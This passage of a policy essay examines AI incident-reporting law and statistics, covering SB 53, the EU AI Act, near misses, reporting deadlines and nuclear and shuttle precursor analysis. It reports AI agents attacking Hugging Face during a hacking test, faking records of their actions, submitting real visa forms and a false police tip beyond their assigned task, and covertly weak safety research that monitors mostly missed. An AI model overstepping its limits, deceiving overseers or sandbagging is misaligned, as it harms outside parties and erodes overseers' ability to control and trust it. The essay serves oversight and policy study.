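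SB 53 creates only some of the conditions for the 7D effect. Only the Attorney General can seek the law's penalties, but it leaves other legal duties intact, so an injured person could still sue for negligence and ask for the company's records. It lacks Casper and colleagues' twelfth objective, which would let courts compare one developer's documents with those of its peers and would expose a company that wrote a vague framework to avoid breaking it. The effect is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it at an AI company, and lawyers who expect a document to appear in court may make it blander.

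The fear of a slope towards heavier rules has proved fairly accurate in California. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards. Early in December, legislators proposed placing outside auditors in major AI companies and extending the rules to more developers (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports on a separate bill that would impose substantive regulation by limiting how much computing the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to AI that improves itself and requiring independently verified monthly safety reports.

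Casper and colleagues would reply that legislators are entitled to act on what they learn. The timing suggests, however, that they learned it mostly from sources other than disclosure laws. The summer's hacking incidents were the obvious prompt. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The public knows about the attack largely because the companies and METR chose to describe it. So the slope in California is real, but it is poor evidence that disclosure laws cause such slopes.

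Congress could end the experiment by overriding the states. Frazier and Thierer argue in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that a few large Democratic states should not decide AI policy for the whole country. WilmerHale notes that AI executives met President Trump in September 2026 to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

A single national rule would spare developers from complying with several versions, and California accepts this principle on a smaller scale, since SB 53 overrides new local rules on catastrophic AI risk. But the three state laws are similar enough that complying with all of them is a modest burden. The effect on evidence depends on the content of a federal replacement. SB 53 already lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least equivalent. Congress could apply the same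 test to safety frameworks, model reports and whistleblower protection before it cancels the state versions.

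## Running an incident reporting system

Disclosure laws require developers to describe the precautions they plan to take. To learn whether those precautions work, governments also need reports of what goes wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of reporting in nine safety-critical industries, found that as of July 2025 only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring them. In July 2026 agents run by OpenAI attacked another company, and the authorities in California and the EU treated the event differently.

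### The Hugging Face case

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected a serious breach of its systems and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, that it had been testing their hacking skills, and that it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. METR's outside investigation followed in late August.

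The public therefore first heard about the attack from its victim. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules require no independent investigation. The brief, by Zaheed Kara (September 2026), makes seven recommendations, which the table compares with the Hugging Face case and the law at the time.

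| GovAI's recommendation | Hugging Face case and current law |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents | State laws cover almost none |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The attack happened during an internal test, and California's law did not reach it |
| Require independent investigation of serious events | METR investigated because OpenAI agreed to it |
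| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | The public learned whose agents they were from OpenAI |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | California asks for little more than a date and a short description |
| Pilot a safe harbor for early, candid reports | No American law on frontier AI offers one |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely |

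### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require that somebody has already suffered harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

The remaining category doesn't require harm. It covers a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

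Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack met all of these conditions. OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, so the evaluation exception arguably did not apply. Deception was harder to judge in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR later found that agents had developed ways to fake records of their actions, which strengthens the case for deception. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because stealing test answers from another company is far less harmful than causing mass casualties.

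Under this definition, a developer must know how dangerous an event was before it can tell whether to report it, although the report is meant to help establish the danger. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when the information is likely to change the government's or the public's view of the risk. That would cover unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. Because a company could argue that an embarrassing event hadn't surprised it, they also want an agency to have the power to refine the categories by regulation. They think a broad definition is reasonable as long as the report is short.

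SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a definition that fits the Hugging Face attack better. It covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because, for example, a model acted on its own without a user's request or a developer's controls failed badly. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but it would not have had to consider whether its agents were deceptive. Pho reports that Wiener, who wrote both measures, thinks Newsom should have chosen the original.

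According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act is an event that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or "serious harm to property or the environment". The firm says businesses have complained that these terms are vague. The vagueness was useful in this case, because harm to property can be serious without reaching $1 billion. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, also tells companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models.

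Herbosch and Bastians (2026) find in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. One possible gap is the Act's exemption for research and testing on models before they reach the market. The July attack involved both a model already on sale and an unreleased one. If it had involved only the unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting it.

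### Near misses and events inside the company

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines. The disaster led the United States to set up a national system for reporting near misses in aviation.

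AI companies now have a US federal definition of a near miss, but no federal duty to report one. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which follows the administration in calling advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI. It defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without being told to, and that breaches limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in control. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so.

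In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary security breach a computer system or its data is the target. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies don't treat this mainly as a control incident, because somebody told the agent to do it. A control incident also doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies as a control incident.

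Anthropic disclosed a less dramatic example in October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but could not load it. The model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. By the end of August it had filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. No state law would have required a report, but the applications look like a control incident under the federal definition because the model left the practice environment its operator had assigned.

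Another case from the same month is harder to classify. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the model submitted an invented sighting through a police form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The federal definition covers "implicit" as well as explicit limits, and most people would think that not lying to the police is implicit in any task. Without the word "implicit", a developer could avoid reporting an incident because it had forgotten to write a rule against what the model did.

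Companies might reasonably fear that a duty to report near misses would overwhelm them and the regulator with paperwork. Drug regulation limits this burden by sorting reports. American drug companies must tell the FDA within 15 days about a side effect that is both serious and unexpected, and they put most other reports into periodic summaries. An AI law could work the same way. Large developers already send California quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and they could add near misses to them. The regulator would still need a way to rank events by severity, and the three agencies list severity scores as future work.

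### Who has to report

The developer usually knows most about an AI incident but may not be the first to notice it. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. Drug safety already works this way, with companies required to report and doctors and patients allowed to. SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one even if OpenAI had not.

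No federal law gives AI developers a general duty to report dangerous behaviour, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. If neither rule applies, a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no duty to tell the public. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported for Axios that on 9 October White House officials told AI companies that notifying the government was "not optional", but did not name a penalty.

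All of these rules work best when a large company runs the model on its own computers and keeps the records. An open model runs on its users' computers, so its developer has no logs. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The paper also reports that by early 2026 people had downloaded and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

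The state laws apply to companies that train frontier models, so a small firm that builds an agent on another company's model has no duties under them. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties for every company in the chain, from the developer to the firm that deploys the agent. They would base these duties on the agent's autonomy, tools and setting rather than on the computing power used to train the model.

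That approach could impose paperwork on thousands of hobbyists and small businesses. A legislature could limit the burden by requiring small operators to report only serious harm to others and letting them report anything else voluntarily on a simple form. Criminals who run open models still wouldn't report themselves, so in those cases the government has to depend on reports from victims, who may not know that an AI attacked them or which one did. Better methods of tracing agents, which GovAI recommends, would help victims more than another duty on developers.

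### Three clocks

Laws set different deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives a developer 15 days after it discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

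A short deadline can force engineers to write reports while they are still trying to stop the damage. The EU's separate rules for high-risk AI systems allow an incomplete first report followed by a full one, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm. Arnold and Llerena suggest the same for frontier models, with the company sending a simple notice first and the details after it has dealt with the problem.

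All these deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, or later, so they don't limit how long an incident can go undetected. In the Philadelphia case, the model sent its false tip on 18 July, but the police didn't notice it because it went to their spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

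Hoefer uses the case to distinguish when an incident occurs, when the developer detects it and when the developer reports it. The whole delay was 81 days, most of it before detection. Anthropic might well have met California's 15-day deadline if the law had applied.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer detected it | Affected party learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
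| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | 7 October |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | By 16 July, by its own detection |

How quickly a company detects incidents depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three break-ins during hacking tests. The search missed some transcripts, including one that contained the January incident, and Anthropic noticed them in August only because it was collecting records to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The less serious cases, including the false tip, were discovered in late September.

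A reporting deadline gives a company no reason to search for incidents and may discourage searching, since a company that hasn't found an incident has nothing to report. A law could require large developers to search their logs at set intervals and to state what they looked for and how much of the logs they covered. Anthropic's scan suggests that a large developer can now do this with its own models. Each incident report should also give all three dates, so that the regulator can tell slow reporting from slow detection.

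### Keeping evidence and investigating

Arnold and Llerena list questions outsiders had after OpenAI's first announcement, including how hard the test environment was to escape, which prompts and incentives the agents had, whether earlier incidents should have warned the company, and how long it took to notice and stop the attack. Reports filed under the state laws would not have answered many of these questions, because the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

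The federal agencies recommend much more, but all of it is voluntary. Their ten practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. According to Hoefer, the recommendations include tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and a report afterwards. A root-cause analysis looks for the underlying failure, such as a missing control, rather than only the event that set off the incident. The agencies also advise developers to strengthen containment before they restart the agents.

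Tamper-resistant logs matter more in AI than in most industries, since some of OpenAI's agents had learned to fake their records. But logs alone can't explain an AI incident, because a model may behave differently each time it runs. Investigators need to recreate the conditions many times to see how often it misbehaves, which requires the exact version of the model, its instructions, its tools and the test environment's settings. A developer that retrains or deletes the model after an incident, perhaps with good intentions, destroys much of the evidence. The rules should specify what to keep and for how long, as GovAI recommends.

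Under the EU's high-risk rules, providers investigate their own incidents, and the code of practice gives signatories a similar task. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, but nothing obliges it to do so after an incident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes, can't write regulations or impose fines, so it has no past regulatory decisions to defend and can blame the regulator as freely as the airline.

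METR did something similar for the Hugging Face attack, but with only as much time and access as OpenAI chose to give. GovAI wants independent investigations to be compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which would require staff. The NTSB has about 400 employees and a budget of more than $100 million a year, while Congress allows CAISI up to $10 million for all of its work. Matias and Zhang add that researchers lack agreed standards for analysing an AI incident and reliable ways to stop a model from misleading investigators. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection and information sharing among the subjects for further work.

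### What to publish

Incident reports do little good if they stay in a state office. California exempts them from its public records law, but from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws limit what officials can share from assessments of companies' internal use of their AI models, although the federal government may need that information most.

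Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A State Department official gave Axios the details of the visa applications anyway. Naming a victim or describing an unfixed flaw can do harm, but a developer can explain how a model got past its controls without doing either.

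Removing names, as aviation does, would protect AI companies less because there are so few of them. Readers could probably guess which laboratory had lost control of 1,200 agents. An annual summary may also arrive too late for a competitor running the same kind of test, as United's private warning did for TWA. Regulators could send the technical lesson to other developers as soon as the affected party has fixed the flaw, and publish a fuller account later. Outside experts who examined the public facts about Hugging Face raised many of the questions that later investigators needed to answer, which is a good reason to publish more than an annual summary.

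### Candour and liability

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect near-miss reports itself in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees a report. The FAA generally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

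AI developers fear lawsuits too. As Hoefer points out, a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

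Shielding reported facts from use in court conflicts with the argument of Casper and colleagues that written records change behaviour because courts can demand them. If a company could keep a damaging fact out of court by reporting it, the threat that makes managers careful would disappear, and victims would lose evidence so that the regulator could gain information.

Protecting the report but not the facts in it avoids much of the conflict. The NTSB's accident reports can't be used as evidence in a suit for damages, but victims can still obtain the flight recordings and question the crew. Under a similar rule, people harmed by an AI agent could still demand the logs. The EU has taken a smaller step by making clear in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the FDA has a similar rule for drug companies.

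How much protection a company needs depends on the penalty for hiding an incident. Suppose the facts would cost it *D* in lawsuits once they were known, the fine for concealment is *F*, and the chance that the facts come out anyway is *q*. Reporting costs *D* and hiding costs *q*(*D* + *F*) on average, so reporting is cheaper when:

*q* > *D*/(*D* + *F*)

If the lawsuits would cost $20 million and the fine is $1 million, California's maximum, reporting saves the company money only if the chance of exposure is above 95 percent. Legal protection that cut the cost of lawsuits to $5 million would lower the threshold to 83 percent. Raising the fine to $100 million without any protection would lower it to 17 percent, and doing both would lower it to about 5 percent. The calculation ignores damage to the company's reputation, which can result from either reporting or concealing an incident, and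 regulators rarely impose the maximum fine.

In this example a large fine does more than a safe harbor, but a safe harbor may still be useful for near misses. Outsiders are unlikely to discover these, so *q* is close to zero and no realistic fine would be enough to make a company report them. The public also loses less by giving up lawsuits over near misses, because there is usually no victim to compensate. For incidents that hurt someone, a legislature could limit the protection to the report itself and withdraw it from a company that reported late or left out what it knew.

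## What incident counts can show about catastrophe

Governments that collect AI incident reports have to interpret them. So far the reports include none of the worst harms, only lesser events that may or may not lead towards a catastrophe. Surgeons, nuclear regulators and rocket engineers have all had to draw conclusions from similar records, and their methods show how much AI regulators can infer from theirs.

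### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that AI models have run for a total of 50 model-years without a catastrophe, a model-year being one model in use for one year. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − *p*, and if the years are independent, the chance of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they can't reject solves:

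(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, who may report no disasters in an operation simply because they haven't performed it often enough.

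For 50 model-years, the limit is about 6 percent per model per year. At that rate, ten models running for one year would have about a 46 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

| True yearly chance per model | Chance of 50 model-years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 6% | 5% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year, but only weak evidence for 0.1 percent over 1 percent. Someone who first thought those two rates equally likely would end up only 61 percent confident in the lower one.

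The limit is also a poor estimate of the danger. After a single clean year, it is 95 percent for any new product, however safe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that people who cautiously use such upper limits in later calculations may make worse decisions. Its advice, "It is better to be candid than conservative", means combining the clean record with everything else people know. A regulator who treated 6 percent as the probability of catastrophe would be mistaking a short record for evidence of danger.

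OpenAI has published a much longer clean record. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level, meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. If there were 20 million runs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 7 million on the rate of top-level alerts. At that rate, the next 20 million runs would still produce three on average.

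The calculation puts an upper limit on the rate of alerts, which can be lower than the rate of scheming. If the monitor catches one case in ten, the upper limit on scheming is ten times higher. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but employees and monitors can miss the same things. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's covertly weak safety research. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of the incidents.

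The rule of three also assumes that each run is an independent test. Twenty million runs of one model share its flaws, and if a flaw appears only in rare circumstances, the runs may never test it. OpenAI's record covered coding work, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test.

### How many incidents reveal a trend

Regulators have more data on lesser incidents than on catastrophes and could use it to look for rising danger before a catastrophe occurs, but incident counts also vary by chance. If incidents average nine a year, there could be five one year and thirteen the next with no change in the danger.

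Suppose a regulator knows that incidents have averaged nine a year and wants to notice if the average doubles. Raising the alarm at 15 incidents would give a false alarm in about 4 percent of ordinary years, within the usual 5 percent allowance. If the true average rose to 18, the count would reach 15 about 79 percent of the time, close to the 80 percent that researchers usually aim for. So the regulator needs about nine expected incidents per period to detect a doubling. If it has to estimate the old average from an earlier period of equal length, it needs about 18 expected incidents in the first period and 36 in the second.

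If serious incidents happen about once a year, a regulator who knows that average would need nine years of data to detect a doubling reliably. A regulator who had to estimate the average would need to compare two periods of 18 years each. A larger change, such as a jump from one incident a year to ten, would be obvious within a year. To notice smaller changes in time, a regulator has to count something more common than serious harm, which is the statistical argument for collecting reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

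Even a clear trend in incident counts may reflect something other than how often incidents happen. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 22 public incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had approved. Four happened in 2025 and 18 in the first nine months of 2026, too large a difference to be luck. But 17 of the 22 came to light between July and September 2026, when developers were searching their old records. Some of the increase therefore comes from more searching, and we can't tell from the list how much.

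The total also depends on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or, if each agent that took part is counted separately, about 700.

### Unreported incidents and unknown use

The number of incident reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

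The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news stories, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. With counts this large, the 55 percent rise can't be due to chance, but more use, more dangerous systems or more press attention could each explain it.

In drug safety, only a small share of harm may be reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug side effects and compared the results with official reports. In the median study, 94 percent of the side effects had gone unreported. Severe harm can go unreported too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which doctors and hospitals had reported only 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic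 epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI incidents gets reported. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent ones from companies, victims, outside researchers and government testers, so mandatory reporting revealed none of them. Suppose a regulator has 10 reports of one type of precursor, a lesser event on a known path to catastrophe. If between 5 and 50 percent of these events are reported, between 20 and 200 of them occurred. Suppose also that each had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of turning into a catastrophe.

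| Share reported | Actual events | Expected catastrophes at 1 in 10,000 | Expected catastrophes at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The same 10 reports are consistent with 0.002 expected catastrophes or with 2. The lower figure would mean there has been little danger, while the higher would mean the world has been lucky, since the chance of no catastrophe would have been about 13 percent. The unknown reporting rate accounts for a factor of 10 in this range, and the unknown link between incidents and catastrophe accounts for a factor of 100. Perfect reporting would remove only the factor of 10, so research on how small failures become large ones would reduce the uncertainty more than a stricter reporting law.

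New reporting laws also distort the trend. If a law raises the share of incidents that are reported from 5 to 10 percent, the number of reports doubles even if the number of incidents stays the same. Legislators who pass such a law should expect the first years of data to look alarming and should not compare them with earlier years.

Incident counts also usually lack a measure of how much a system is used, which epidemiologists call exposure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. In hospitals, the same harms would give different rates depending on the denominator, which could be every output an AI system produces, every clinical decision it informs or every patient visit that involves it.

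Researchers can sometimes estimate exposure from partial figures. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how many conversations involved a chatbot encouraging an American user's suicidal thoughts or failing to discourage them. They combined estimates of user numbers with OpenAI's figures on how often users raise the subject and how its models respond, and assumed that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. By their estimate, harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. All conversations in which users raised the subject grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60 to 33 percent.

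The estimate is rough but still far better than the raw count. Mengesha and colleagues' uncertainty model gave a 59 percent probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, and a 10 percent probability that both had risen. The raw count they took from the AI Incident Database rose from two such cases for 2024 to between 10,000 and 110,000 for 2025, mostly because two entries each described large numbers of conversations. The researchers could not classify the trend for cyberattacks, since attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

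### Rare losses and changing models

Catastrophic losses have a heavy tail: a few very large events account for much of the total damage. Suppose an ordinary incident causes 1 unit of damage and one incident in 10,000 causes a million. The true average is about 101 units. A regulator who studied 1,000 incidents would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no large ones, and in that case would estimate the average at 1. Studying more ordinary incidents would barely improve the estimate until a large one happened.

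Small and large harms also don't have to rise and fall together. In Great Britain in 2025, road deaths fell by 3 percent while the combined number of people killed or seriously injured rose by 4 percent, according to *Reported road casualties Great Britain provisional results 2025*. This happened even though road deaths and injuries have much the same causes. A chatbot's bad legal advice and an engineered epidemic are less closely linked, and the AI incident databases mix harms as different as these.

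New models also make incident counts harder to interpret, because each one may behave better than the last or be able to do more damage. The 6 percent limit came from adding up 50 model-years as if all the models were alike. If only 10 of those years belong to the current generation, the limit for that generation is 26 percent, and a model released yesterday has no record. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, wrote that "novel risks can emerge" as AI systems work on their own for longer. Data on models that worked for minutes may not cover what can go wrong over days.

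### How nuclear regulators learn from small failures

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has worked on a version of this problem since 1979. Damage to a reactor's core is too rare for the NRC to estimate the risk by counting cases, so it studies lesser events and calculates how close each one came to causing such damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the method. Plants must report certain faults and unplanned events. Staff screen each report and enter the serious ones into a computer model of that plant, which calculates the chance of core damage given what has already gone wrong.

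For example, suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power, leaving it dependent on diesel generators. If all the generators fail once in 1,000 such events, and the operators then fail to restore cooling in time once in 100, the storm created a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage. (These numbers are invented.) The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000.

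*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a typical year at nuclear plants. The plants filed 165 reports, and staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, of which nine were precursors. An inspection added a tenth. Some of the year's events were much closer to disaster than they looked. A faulty fan control at the Catawba plant, which undermined a backup generator for 274 days, carried a risk of between 1 and 10 in a million. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant, which took 41 minutes to put out, carried a risk of 6 in a million. An incident database based on news stories would probably have included the fire and missed the faulty fan control.

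The NRC's figures also have a heavy tail. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. Hunter found no upward trend in precursors and concluded that oversight remains effective. Seventy-four events are enough to detect a doubling in frequency between the first half of the decade and the second, but two are not, so the finding is weakest for the events that accounted for most of the risk.

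### The Challenger O-rings

On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers and managers held a three-hour teleconference. They worried that the forecast temperature of 31°F (about −1°C) would affect the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged these seals on seven of the 23 earlier flights with usable data. Those seven had launched at temperatures between 53°F and 75°F, with no clear pattern between temperature and damage, and Challenger's launch went ahead.

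The other 16 flights, with no damage, had all launched at 66°F or warmer. Including them reveals a link between cold and damage, because all four launches below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. The University of Waterloo uses the case to teach statistics students about judging a trend from only part of the data. An AI regulator has the same problem as the engineers if it receives reports of failures but no information on the runs in which nothing went wrong.

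Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used data from the earlier flights to estimate the chance of each step from gas eroding the first seal to gas breaking through the second. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent. The number of past disasters, zero in 24 flights, could rule out only average failure rates above about 12 percent and gave no information about the effect of temperature.

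No earlier shuttle had launched below 53°F, so the estimate for 31°F extends the pattern well beyond the data. Another reason for caution is that the statisticians knew which part had failed, as did a National Academies committee that used the O-rings as a worked example after the accident. But before the launch, the O-rings were one worry among many.

Later analysts tried to find the weak points in advance. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell began studying the shuttle's heat-protection tiles in 1988 at NASA's invitation, as she describes in an essay in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Her model combined where debris was likely to hit with what lay beneath each tile, and she found that about 15 percent of the tiles accounted for about 85 percent of the risk. But such analysis only helps if people act on it. By 2003, NASA had come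 to accept foam breaking off the fuel tank as routine. That year, a piece damaged Columbia's wing, causing the shuttle to break up on its return.

### What an AI equivalent would need

An AI regulator would need a causal model that links each kind of precursor to a catastrophe. The model would list the safeguards that remain after an agent escapes from a test, such as the defences of outside systems, the people watching for intruders and ways to shut the agent down. It would also estimate how often each one fails.

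Several groups have built parts of such a model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, starts from the nuclear industry's methods and proposes tracing causal chains from an AI system's features to harm in society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws such chains as flowcharts from hazard to harm, with less emphasis on numbers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists as open questions which smaller failures are warnings of larger ones and how far anyone can extrapolate from them. None of these papers gives a probability of catastrophe for a particular AI incident, and nobody appears to have built a working equivalent of the NRC's method.

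Bouke comes closest on the first step, an agent going beyond its approved limits. The rate of such incidents is how often agents try multiplied by how often their surroundings let them succeed. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, agents attempted forbidden actions in 82 percent of runs and succeeded in 41 percent. In another, agents tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Judged by successes alone, the second group of agents would look much safer, although they tried more often. Better containment probably kept the number down, and the same agents would have caused more incidents at a developer with weaker containment.

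To use this method, regulators need records of blocked attempts as well as successful ones. None of the 22 incident reports that Bouke examined included the number of attempts before the successful one. Of 102 evaluations of AI agents, only 11 fully distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and none recorded everything the calculation requires.

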